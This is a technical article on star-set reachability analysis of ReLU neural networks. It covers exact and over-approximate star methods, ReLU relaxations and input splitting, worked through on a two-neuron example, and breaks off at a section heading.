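# Star sets and input splitting in the reachability analysis of ReLU neural networks

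## What a star set is and what it means to split one

Reachability analysis of a neural network computes every output that the network can produce from a given set of inputs. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of a system instead of sampling its behaviour. A star set is one way to represent the sets computed at each layer. It consists of a centre, some direction vectors, and a list of linear inequalities that limit how far one may go from the centre along those directions. Star sets come from the study of linear control systems. They suit ReLU networks because these networks are piecewise linear, and a star set can be passed through a single linear piece without error. When the input set covers several pieces, the analysis must either split the set or approximate the result.

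Testing cannot replace this kind of computation. The usual reason, given in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), is that the input space is effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on inputs outside it.

### The network and the safety question

A feed-forward network sends a vector of inputs through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W, adds an offset vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer is a neuron. A neuron is on when the number z that enters its ReLU is positive, and off when z is negative. At z = 0, both cases give the same output.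 The last layer often has no ReLU.

To check that a network F is safe, one first chooses an input set I, most often a box with a lower and an upper bound for each input. For an image classifier, the box might hold every picture whose pixels differ from those of a given picture by at most ε. The reachable set F(I) = {F(x) : x ∈ I} contains the outputs that F produces from inputs in I. One also chooses a set U of unsafe outputs, which, like the box, is described by linear inequalities. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the set I could contain the situations in which two aircraft approach head-on, and U the outputs that advise no turn. The network is safe on I if F(I) and U have no point in common. Otherwise, some input in I is a counterexample.

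### Why a ReLU network is flat in pieces

Suppose one knows, for every hidden neuron, whether it is on or off. That record is the activation pattern. For a single hidden layer, write it as a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Applying ReLU now amounts to multiplying by D, and a network with one hidden layer becomes

F(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂).

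That is an affine function, with one matrix and one offset. Further layers add factors to the product, but the function remains affine.

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region. Once the states of the earlier neurons are fixed, the value entering the next neuron is an affine function of x, so the condition that this neuron is on (or off) is a single linear inequality. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the region is a convex polyhedron with one inequality per hidden neuron. The paper's term is "activation region", because two neighbouring patterns can yield the same affine function, and the network is then linear on a larger piece. This distinction doesn't affect a method that handles each pattern separately.

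A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that for many practical problems the input set meets far fewer. In principle, we can settle the safety question by taking each linear region that meets I, applying its affine map to the part of I inside it, and checking whether the image meets U.

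A program that does this has to repeatedly cut sets with planes and map them by matrices. A polytope (a bounded region with flat faces) is usually stored as a list of faces or a list of vertices. *SyReNN* (2021), which describes a tool for networks with low-dimensional input sets, explains that a list of faces makes cutting efficient but mapping hard, while a list of vertices does the reverse. Converting back and forth is a poor solution because a box in 50 dimensions has 100 faces and more than 10^15 vertices.

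### The star and its operations

A star is a triple (c, V, P). The centre c is a point in n-dimensional space, and V is an n × m matrix whose columns are the basis vectors. The predicate P is a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on m coefficients α = (α₁, …, αₘ). The star represents all points c + Vα whose coefficients satisfy the predicate. Any polytope can be written as a star with its centre at the origin, the coordinate directions as basis vectors, and the polytope's inequalities as P. When the polytope is the input set of a network, the coefficients of this first star are the inputs.

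Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, state and prove the operations that an analysis needs. Mapping a star by x ↦ Wx + b gives the star

(Wc + b, WV, P),

because W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α. The predicate stays as it was.

To intersect a star with a half-space Hx ≤ g, substitute c + Vα for x. The condition turns into

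(HV)α ≤ g − Hc,

and the new star keeps its centre and basis vectors while P gains this one inequality.

The lowest value of the i-th coordinate is cᵢ plus the minimum of Vᵢα subject to Cα ≤ d, where Vᵢ is the i-th row of V, and the highest value is cᵢ plus the maximum under the same constraints. Finding each value is a linear program (LP), the minimisation or maximisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, for which fast standard solvers exist. The same solvers can decide whether a star is empty, meaning that no α satisfies its predicate. To answer the safety question for an output star, one adds the inequalities of U to P and checks whether any α satisfies them all.

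For example, let the input set be the square −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, and let a layer compute x₁ = 1 + 2α₁ + α₂ and x₂ = α₂. The mapped star is a parallelogram with centre (1, 0) and basis vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1). Two LPs give the range of x₁ as −2 to 4. To keep only the part with x₁ ≤ 0, we set H = (1, 0) and g = 0, which adds the inequality 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1 to the predicate. The resulting set is a triangle with corners (−2, −1), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The program does not need to compute these corners, because it stores the triangle as the same centre and basis vectors with five inequalities.

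Star sets take less computation than polytopes stored by their faces mainly because affine maps are easier to apply to them. To map a polytope by y = Wx + b when W is square and invertible, one can substitute W⁻¹(y − b) for x in each face inequality. Otherwise, one has to find the faces of the image by eliminating variables or by converting to vertices and back, and the number of faces can grow steeply. ReLU networks constantly produce matrices that are not invertible, because layers differ in width and every neuron that is off replaces a row of the matrix with zeros. In *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) give a number of steps that grows with n³ for a polytope stored by its faces, and only for square matrices of full rank. For a star with n basis vectors, they give on the order of mn² steps for a matrix with m rows, whatever its rank.

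Cutting a star with a half-space takes slightly more arithmetic than cutting a polytope stored by its faces. Both add one inequality to their list of constraints, but the star also requires computing HV. Finding a range requires LPs in both cases, but the star's LPs have one unknown per coefficient instead of one per neuron. If five inputs feed a layer of 50 neurons, the star's LPs have five unknowns instead of 50.

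Zonotopes, another common choice, are stars whose predicate is only −1 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 for each coefficient. A zonotope is thus an affine image of a box. Its ranges can be computed without an LP, because coordinate i runs from cᵢ minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of V to cᵢ plus that sum, which in the example above is 1 ± (2 + 1). Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so none can represent the triangle in the example, which is not symmetric about any point. A star is still a star after it is cut, which is generally not true of zonotopes.

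### From control systems to networks

Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) introduced generalized star sets in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* to find all the states that a linear system can reach from a set of starting states. Existing methods either followed every vertex of the starting set, of which there may be exponentially many, or ran a simulation from each of many small neighbourhoods. Their method uses superposition instead. The state of a linear system at time t is an affine function of its starting state, so an n-dimensional system needs only n + 1 simulations, one from the star's centre and one from the centre plus each basis vector.

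Their example is a car with a constant acceleration of 2, whose speed and position both start between 2 and 4. After two units of time, the centre, written as (speed, position), has moved from (3, 3) to (7, 13). The basis vector for speed has changed from (1, 0) to (1, 2), since one extra unit of starting speed adds two units of distance. The basis vector for position is still (0, 1). If the starting set is a disc instead of a square, the centre and basis vectors move in the same way, and only the predicate differs.

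That first definition allowed any predicate but no more basis vectors than dimensions. In *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) restricted the predicate to linear inequalities so that an LP solver could check a star against the unsafe set. They also dropped the limit on basis vectors, because each control input at each time step added new ones. They were targeting large systems, the biggest with more than 10,000 dimensions. Neural network analysis also needs stars with more basis vectors than dimensions. For example, if a classifier takes hundreds of pixels and returns ten scores, the star for its output has hundreds of basis vectors in a ten-dimensional space.

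*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) carried stars over from linear control systems to neural networks, with layers replacing time steps. An earlier exact method used ordinary polyhedra. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which describes a verification tool, attributes that method's slowness to the computation needed for affine maps and to constant conversion between faces and vertices. Stars solved this problem, but they could not remove the nonlinearity of ReLU, which has no counterpart in a linear control system.

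### Two ways to split, and two kinds of answer

In the example above, x₁ ranges from −2 to 4. If x₁ is the input to a ReLU neuron, that neuron is off for some points of the star and on for others. Such a neuron is called unstable, and no single affine map describes its effect on the whole star.

Neuron splitting cuts the star along the surface x₁ = 0. One part gains the inequality 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1, the other gains the reverse inequality, and the neuron has one fixed state on each part. The cut is made at a hidden layer, but it also divides the input square along the line 2α₁ + α₂ = −1, because the coefficients are still the original inputs. Tran and colleagues use this fact to prove that if an output star intersects the unsafe set, its final predicate, together with the original centre and basis vectors, describes the complete set of counterexamples in that piece, meaning all the inputs that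 lead to unsafe outputs.

Input splitting cuts the initial set into smaller pieces, usually boxes, without regard to the neurons. Cutting the square at α₁ = 0 gives a right half where x₁ lies between 0 and 4, so the neuron is always on, and a left half where x₁ ranges from −2 to 2, so the neuron can be on or off. Input splitting has the advantage that the pieces remain boxes, which every method can handle, and that one cut may settle whether many neurons are on or off.

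An exact analysis returns the true reachable set. The exact star method computes this set by splitting the star at every unstable neuron, and its result is a union of stars. An over-approximate analysis returns a larger set that contains the true one. The approx-star method, for instance, keeps a single star and encloses the graph of ReLU at each unstable neuron in a triangle. If the larger set does not intersect U, neither does the true reachable set, and the network is safe on I. If the larger set intersects U, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the points in the intersection. The NNV tool then runs simulations to look for a real counterexample and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

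Two terms describe this difference. A method is sound if the property really holds whenever the method returns "holds". Liu and colleagues call a method complete if it never returns "unknown" and if every violation it reports is real. They list termination after finitely many steps as a separate requirement. Exact star analysis is sound and complete, while approx-star is only sound. (These are claims about calculation with real numbers. The survey leaves out the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic.)

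Splitting can recover precision that an over-approximation loses. Branch and bound computes an over-approximation on a set, and if the result is too loose to decide the question, it splits the set and repeats the computation on the parts, where fewer neurons are unstable. If it splits on the signs of neurons' inputs, the procedure must terminate, because there are at most 2^N activation patterns and the analysis is exact on a piece with only one. Splitting the input box does not guarantee termination. If the reachable set touches the unsafe set at a single point, the procedure can go on forever splitting boxes around the input that maps to that point, without reaching a verdict.

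## A two-neuron network worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough for both star methods to fit on paper. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

In matrix form, W₁ = [1 1; 1 −1], where the semicolon separates the rows, W₂ = [1 1], and both offsets are zero.

For this network we can find the true range without any verification method. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the output equals x₁ + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2, which simplifies to

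y = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

So y ranges from 0 to 2, and it equals 2 along the edge x₁ = 1. A verifier must work from the weights because it doesn't have such a formula.

### Splitting at both neurons

The input star has centre c = (0, 0), basis matrix V = [1 0; 0 1] and predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, so the coefficients are the inputs. The first layer's affine map changes V to [1 1; 1 −1] and leaves the centre and predicate unchanged. In the plane of z₁ and z₂, the resulting star is a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Four LPs, two per neuron, give the range −2 to 2 for both z₁ and z₂, so both neurons are unstable.

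Tran and colleagues apply ReLU to one neuron at a time, in an operation they call stepReLU. If the neuron's lower bound is zero or more, the star passes through unchanged. If its upper bound is zero or less, stepReLU sets the neuron's entry of c and its row of V to zero. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the neuron is unstable, and stepReLU splits the star at z = 0. It leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the same entry and row to zero in the negative part.

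At z₁, the positive part keeps V = [1 1; 1 −1], with the added inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0. The negative part has V = [0 0; 1 −1], with the added inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. Both parts can include the line α₁ + α₂ = 0, because ReLU gives zero there either way. On each star, z₂ = α₁ − α₂ still ranges from −2 to 2, so the second stepReLU splits both stars. The output layer then adds the two rows of each basis matrix. The centre remains at zero throughout, and the box inequalities stay in every predicate.

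| Inequalities added to the box | V after the hidden layer | V at the output | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | [1 1; 1 −1] | [2 0] | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | [1 1; 0 0] | [1 1] | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | [0 0; 1 −1] | [1 −1] | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | [0 0; 0 0] | [0 0] | 0 | 0 |

The union of the four ranges is [0, 2], as expected. Liu and colleagues organize the same computation by activation pattern instead of by neuron. For each pattern of a layer, they add the inequalities that select it to the predicate and leave the basis vectors unchanged until they apply the activation. This order gives the same four stars.

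The stars can overlap. After the hidden layer, the star with both neurons on is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Two of the others are edges of that triangle, and the last is its corner at the origin. The triangle alone gives the set of possible outputs, but we need the other stars to know which inputs lead to which outputs.

Suppose that outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. Adding y ≥ 1.5 to each final predicate gives the unsafe inputs in each piece. With both neurons on, the condition is 2α₁ ≥ 1.5, which leaves the part of that piece where α₁ ≥ 0.75. With only the first neuron on, the condition is α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5, which leaves a triangle with corners (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). With only the second on, the unsafe inputs form the mirror image of that triangle. With both off, the output is 0, so no inputs are unsafe. Together, the unsafe regions fill 9/64 of the input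 square, about 14 percent, and every point outside them is safe. If the unsafe outputs began at 2.5, all four predicates would be infeasible, and the analysis would prove the network safe.

### What the cuts do to the input square

The lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the input square. The exact method therefore cuts the square into four triangles that meet at the origin, and each triangle is one linear region of the network.

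Because the input basis here is the identity, the basis matrix of each output star is the derivative of the network on its region. On the triangle where both neurons are on, y = 2x₁ has the partial derivatives 2 and 0, and the star's matrix is [2 0]. In general, the output matrix is the derivative W₂DW₁ times the basis matrix of the input star, where D is the diagonal matrix that records the activation pattern. If we had written a smaller box, with sides from −0.1 to 0.1, as a star with coefficients from −1 to 1, its basis would have been 0.1 times the identity and the output matrix would have been [0.2 0].

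An ordinary local linearisation also uses a derivative, but it needs an error term because the derivative changes away from the chosen point. Within a linear region the derivative is constant, so the error is zero. Over the whole square, the best single affine approximation of y is x₁ + 1/2, which is off by 1/2 at the origin and along the entire boundary. No affine function does better, because its value at the origin is the average of its values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The part of y that isn't affine, max(|x₁|, |x₂|), is 0 at the origin and 1 at both corners, so any affine approximation of y must be off by at least 1/2 at one of these three points.

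The centre of an output star is the image of the original centre under the region's affine function, even if the original centre lies outside that region. If the predicate excludes α = 0, the network may never produce the output at the star's centre. The star is still correct, because the predicate determines which points belong to it.

### One star and two triangles

Approx-star avoids the cuts. For an unstable neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of ReLU consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains them is the triangle with those three points as corners. Its lower sides give r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, where r stands for the neuron's output. The upper side joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so it rises by u over a distance of u − l, and the third inequality is

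r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes r ≤ z/2 + 1.

The method treats r as a new coefficient of the star. For the first neuron we add α₃, zero the old first row of V, and append a column with a 1 in that row, so that V becomes [0 0 1; 1 −1 0]. The predicate gains

−α₃ ≤ 0, α₁ + α₂ − α₃ ≤ 0, α₃ − (α₁ + α₂)/2 ≤ 1.

The second neuron introduces α₄ in the same way, with α₁ − α₂ in place of α₁ + α₂. The star for the hidden layer then has centre (0, 0), basis matrix [0 0 1 0; 0 0 0 1] and ten inequalities, four from the box and three from each triangle. At the output, the basis matrix is V = [0 0 1 1], so y = α₃ + α₄.

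The original inputs have disappeared from V, but they still limit y through the predicate. Adding the two upper inequalities gives

y ≤ (α₁ + α₂)/2 + 1 + (α₁ − α₂)/2 + 1 = α₁ + 2,

and since α₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. The star reaches this value at α = (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5), and its lowest value is 0, so the computed range is [0, 3]. Had we kept only the separate ranges of the two ReLU outputs, 0 to 2 each, we would have got [0, 4]. The star does better because its predicate records that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs.

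Anyone who programs this from the 2019 paper should check one constant. Substituting z = cᵢ + Vᵢα into the third inequality, with Vᵢ the i-th row of V, gives

αₘ₊₁ − (u/(u − l))Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l).

The algorithm listing of Tran and colleagues gives the triangle inequality correctly but prints the constant on the right-hand side as (ul/(u − l))(1 − cᵢ). For the neurons here, the correct constant is 1, and the printed formula yields −1. With −1, the inequality becomes r ≤ z/2 − 1, which is compatible with r ≥ 0 only if z ≥ 2 and with r ≥ z only if z ≤ −2. No point satisfies all three inequalities, so the star would be empty. An empty star intersects no unsafe set, so a program with this error would report the network as safe whatever the specification.

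The slip looks like a typo, because the printed constant lacks only the minus sign and the division by l in the correct one, −(ul/(u − l))(1 − cᵢ/l). *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) restates the algorithm with the correct inequality, as does *Star Set Reachability*, VeriVITAL's documentation page for the NNV tool.

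### Where the extra unit comes from

The true maximum of y is 2, but approx-star gives 3. At a given z, the top of the triangle is 1 − |z|/2 above the true ReLU value. This gap is 0 at z = ±2 and largest at z = 0, where it is 1. The bound on y would be tight at an input only if z₁ and z₂ were both ±2 there, but |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2 everywhere in the square. The two gaps add up to 2 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), which is at least 1.

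Antal and colleagues describe the triangle as the tightest possible relaxation of ReLU, which is true for a single neuron when only the range of its input z is known. Using the ranges of x₁ and x₂ as well gives better inequalities. The output of the first neuron never exceeds 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. Likewise, the second neuron's output never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding these two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any split. However, a neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities. Relaxations that treat several neurons together are also tighter than the triangle, but Antal and colleagues warn that these, too, often need exponentially many constraints.

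One can also split some neurons and relax the rest. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this for hybrid zonotopes, a set representation that uses binary variables for the on and off states. It applies the triangle relaxation only to selected unstable neurons, because relaxing all of them tends to make the computed sets too large. In the two-neuron network, splitting at z₁ and relaxing z₂ leaves the upper bound on y at 3. The part with z₁ ≥ 0 still contains the input (1, 1), where z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, and the triangle allows the second neuron an output of 1 there. In the other part, the bound falls to 2.

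In a deeper network, the excess from one layer also affects the next. Suppose we add a neuron that computes ReLU(y − 2.5). This neuron is always off because y never exceeds 2. Approx-star computes an input range of −2.5 to 0.5, so it treats the neuron as unstable and encloses it in another triangle. The computed output then reaches 0.5, although the true output is always 0.

### Parallelograms and pairs of inequalities

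Two other relaxations share the triangle's upper side but have different lower bounds. An analysis with zonotopes can't use the triangle, so it encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram whose lower side runs through the origin, parallel to the upper one. DeepPoly, a verifier that stores linear bounds for each neuron, keeps one lower and one upper inequality. Tran and colleagues use r ≥ 0 as the lower inequality in their illustration of DeepPoly, and say the restriction to two inequalities keeps the computation from growing too large. Their star method keeps all three of the triangle's inequalities.

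The table applies each relaxation to both neurons, with l = −2 and u = 2. The last column gives the lowest value of y − x₁ that the relaxation allows. The true minimum of y − x₁ is 0, because it equals max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

| Relaxation | Inequalities for r | Area | Range of y | Lowest y − x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle (approx-star) | r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ z/2 + 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Two inequalities (DeepPoly) | r ≥ 0, r ≤ z/2 + 1 | 4 | 0 to 3 | −1 |
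| Parallelogram (zonotope) | r ≥ z/2, r ≤ z/2 + 1 | 4 | −1 to 3 | 0 |

All three relaxations give the same upper bound of 3, because they share the upper side, but only the triangle proves both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x₁. The parallelogram proves y ≥ x₁, since its lower sides add up to (z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₁. It can't prove y ≥ 0 because it allows negative outputs, which ReLU never produces. The DeepPoly pair proves y ≥ 0 but not y ≥ x₁, because at the input (1, 0) it allows both neurons to output zero. If r ≥ z replaces r ≥ 0 at one or both neurons, the pair proves neither bound.

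In exchange, we can compute the zonotope's range, here 1 ± 2, without an LP, whereas a star with triangle constraints in its predicate requires solving one LP for each bound.

### How the two methods grow

Each unstable neuron can double the number of stars in the exact method. Tran and colleagues give the worst case for N neurons as 2^N stars, each with up to N more inequalities than the input star. If the input star has m coefficients and p inequalities, and the safety specification has s inequalities, the final check consists of up to 2^N feasibility problems, each with m unknowns and N + p + s inequalities. For the two-neuron network with a single threshold on y, this gives four problems, each with two unknowns and seven inequalities. Approx-star produces one star with at most N additional coefficients and 3N additional inequalities, so its final check for this network is one problem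 with four unknowns and eleven inequalities.

In the worst case, a network with 300 hidden neurons produces about 2 × 10^90 stars under exact analysis, and one star with 300 extra coefficients and 900 extra inequalities under over-approximate analysis.

Real networks usually produce far fewer stars than the exact method's limit, partly because of geometry. Suppose the hidden layer has a third neuron with z₃ = x₁ − 1/2. The line x₁ = 1/2 crosses three of the four triangles in the input square and misses the one on the left, where x₁ is never positive. The exact method therefore ends with seven non-empty stars instead of eight, and three lines can divide a plane into at most seven regions. The stepReLU listing in the 2019 paper computes each neuron's range once, before the layer's first cut, so it would cut the left triangle too and create an eighth, empty star. VeriVITAL recommends using LPs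 to detect such empty stars early and drop them. It also suggests processing the stars on several processor cores, which works because no star depends on another.

The single star of approx-star takes more computation to analyze with each layer, because every LP includes all the coefficients and inequalities added so far. Many of these LPs are unnecessary. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which adapts both star methods to images, first determines where splits may occur, then computes exact ranges only for those positions.

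NNV also offers a relaxed version of approx-star, with a factor between 0 and 1 that controls how often it uses LPs. At 0 it solves LPs for every neuron and gives the same result as approx-star, while at 1 it uses only estimated bounds. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), the relaxed star contains the approx-star, which contains the exact set. With the added neuron ReLU(y − 2.5), an estimate from the separate ranges of α₃ and α₄ would give y a maximum of 4 instead of 3, which would raise the neuron's maximum output from 0.5 to 1.5.

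VeriVITAL also lists input splitting as a way to limit the number of stars. Splitting also helps approx-star, because the neurons that remain unstable on a smaller piece usually have bounds l and u closer to zero, which reduces the triangle area u|l|/2.

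## The same network with its input cut into a grid

On a smaller input set, approx-star's triangles are smaller and fewer neurons need one. For the two-neuron network, simple formulas give the size of both effects and the number of extra boxes required.

### The height of the triangle

The upper side of the triangle is the line u(z − l)/(u − l). To the left of zero, ReLU outputs 0, so the whole height of this line is error, and it grows as z rises. To the right of zero, ReLU outputs z, and the difference is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z rises. The gap is therefore largest at the kink, z = 0, where it equals

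g = −lu/(u − l).

If w is the width u − l and p is the fraction of that width below zero, then l = −pw and u = (1 − p)w, so g = p(1 − p)w. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, the gap is at most a quarter of the width, and it reaches a quarter only when l = −u. If nine tenths of the range lies on one side of zero, the gap is 0.09w. Since 1/g = 1/u + 1/|l|, g falls whenever either bound moves towards zero.

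If both bounds halve, the gap halves too. For smooth polynomial activations, the method in *BernBRS* (2026) reduces the gap by a factor of about four when it halves a neuron's interval, because a smooth curve looks straighter at closer range. ReLU's kink has the same shape at every magnification. But the kink is only at zero, so if we cut a neuron's range into ten pieces, at most one of them has zero in its interior. On the others, ReLU is a straight line and the star method makes no error.

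The gaps also limit the error at the output. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) study networks with one hidden layer, relaxed with the same triangle. They show that the computed maximum exceeds the true one by at most the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by its neuron's output weight, counting only neurons with positive weights. This assumes that the relaxed and true networks reach their maxima at the same input, which they expect to be roughly true in practice. The assumption holds for the two-neuron network, where the input (1, 0) maximises both versions. The two largest gaps add up to 2, and the actual excess is 1.

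### Four boxes, then sixteen

Cut each side of the input square into n equal parts, with n even, so that each box has side h = 2/n and the grid lines pass through the origin. For n = 2, the boxes are the four quadrants. In the top right quadrant, both inputs lie between 0 and 1. There z₁ ranges from 0 to 2, so the first neuron is always on, while z₂ ranges from −1 to 1 and the second neuron is unstable. Its triangle gives r ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2, and therefore

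y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 2.5. In the bottom right quadrant the neurons swap roles, and the bound is again 2.5, at (1, −1). In each left quadrant, one neuron is off and the other is unstable, which gives a bound of 1. The bound for the whole square is the largest of the four, 2.5, down from 3 before the cut.

The largest bound over the boxes is valid for the whole input set because every input lies in some box. Anderson and colleagues also prove that this bound is never looser than the bound on the uncut set, though a poor cut may not make it any tighter.

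The general case follows from counting. On a box of side h, z₁ and z₂ each cover a range of width 2h, and the ends of that range are multiples of h. Zero lies strictly inside it only when it runs from −h to h. For z₁, this happens in the n boxes along one diagonal of the square, and for z₂ in the n boxes along the other. The diagonals have no box in common when n is even. So 2n boxes have one unstable neuron each, with a gap of h/2, and the remaining n² − 2n boxes have none. The highest bound comes from the boxes at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the stable neuron contributes 2 and the unstable one contributes its gap:

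y ≤ 2 + h/2 = 2 + 1/n.

| Boxes | Boxes with an unstable neuron | Upper bound on y | Stars if the exact method runs on every box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 2.25 | 24 |
| 64 | 16 | 2.125 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.1 | 120 |
| 256 | 32 | 2.0625 | 288 |

The linear programs also get smaller. On the whole square, approx-star ends with four coefficients and ten inequalities. On a box with one unstable neuron, it ends with three coefficients and seven inequalities. On a box with no unstable neurons, it ends with two coefficients, one for each input, and four inequalities, one for each side of the box.

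The average error falls faster than the worst error. Boxes with an unstable neuron make up a share 2/n = h of the square, and inside them the upper bound exceeds the true output by h/3 on average. Averaged over all inputs, the excess is h²/3, which falls by a factor of four each time h halves. But a safety proof depends on the worst input, where the error only halves.

In a deeper network, splitting the input can remove an error all at once. On the uncut square, approx-star wrongly treated the extra neuron ReLU(y − 2.5) as unstable, which gave a false output of up to 0.5. With four boxes, the computed maximum of y is 2.5, so the neuron's input never rises above zero. Approx-star then classifies the neuron as off, and the false output disappears. For ReLU(y − 2.1), removing the false output would take 100 boxes.

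### The price in higher dimensions

Halving h in the square takes four times as many boxes, because each of the two inputs has twice as many parts. With d inputs, it takes 2^d times as many, which is 32 times for five inputs and more than a million times for twenty. The number of parts can differ between inputs. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018), which covers the input set with boxes in this way, gives the product of these numbers as the upper limit on the number of boxes.

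Cutting only some of the inputs avoids this growth but narrows the ranges less. *BernBRS* estimates that if one input accounts for a share S of the width of a neuron's range, halving that input's interval multiplies the width by about 1 − S/2. In the two-neuron network, each input accounts for half the width of z₁, so halving the interval of x₁ shrinks the width from 4 to 3. If a hundred inputs contributed equally, halving the interval of one would narrow the range by half a percent.

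*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) reports measurements that fit this pattern. The paper bounds the outputs of random networks with CROWN, which gives each neuron one lower and one upper linear bound, and allows up to 100 CROWN runs per network. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the paper's adaptive splitting reduced the average error of the lower bounds from 0.215 to 0.0035, a factor of about 60. With four inputs and a hidden layer of the same size, the error fell from 4.51 to 0.50, a factor of nine. The number of inputs isn't the only difference, because the second group also had ten outputs instead of two. Still, one would expect a smaller gain with four inputs, since a uniform grid of about 100 boxes divides each input into ten parts when there are two inputs and only about three parts when there are four.

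An error proportional to the side of the box is not peculiar to stars. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduces the verifier ReluVal, proves a similar result for interval arithmetic, where the analysis keeps only a lower and an upper value for each neuron. If we cut every input into N equal parts, the computed output range is wider than the true one by at most

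2L·w(X)/N,

where w(X) is the width of the input box and L is a constant that limits how much the network's interval calculation can widen a range. The paper's formula for the refined output lists only N boxes, the ones along the diagonal of the grid, but covering the whole input set takes all N^d.

For the two-neuron network, L is 4 and w(X) is 2, so the guarantee is 16/N. The actual error of interval arithmetic is h = 2/N, twice that of approx-star. Intervals also make this error in every box along the right edge of the square, including those that no kink crosses. In the box where x₁ runs from 1 − h to 1 and x₂ from 0 to h, interval arithmetic adds the maximum of z₁, at x₂ = h, to the maximum of z₂, at x₂ = 0, and gets 2 + h. A star uses the same x₂ for both neurons and gets 2. Every cut therefore tightens the interval bounds, but only cuts that affect an unstable neuron tighten those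 of approx-star.

### Why a grid needs a margin

Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 2 + m for some margin m. The grid bound 2 + 1/n is low enough once n is at least 1/m, so the proof takes about 1/m² boxes. Proving y ≤ 2.1 takes 100 boxes, y ≤ 2.01 takes 10,000, and y ≤ 2.001 takes a million.

The statement y ≤ 2 is true, but approx-star cannot prove it with any finite grid, even one with uneven boxes. Some box must contain the corner (1, 1). If its sides have lengths a and b, then z₂ ranges from −a to b on it, and approx-star allows the second neuron an output of ab/(a + b) at the corner. The first neuron already contributes 2 there, so the bound stays above 2 however small the box is. The exact method proves y ≤ 2 directly with its four stars.

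The difference arises because the grid cuts the square parallel to the axes, while the kinks run along its diagonals. The edges of the boxes can approximate a diagonal but never coincide with it. If the two neurons had computed ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), their kinks would have run along the axes, and four boxes would have given an exact result.

*Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves in general that the error of the LP relaxation tends to zero as the parts get smaller, and that a finite partition whose cuts follow the kinks makes it exactly zero.

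A real specification will rarely touch the reachable set exactly. But the number of boxes grows as 1/m^d, where m is the margin, so a small margin has much the same effect as none when the program has a time limit.

### Running the exact method on the boxes

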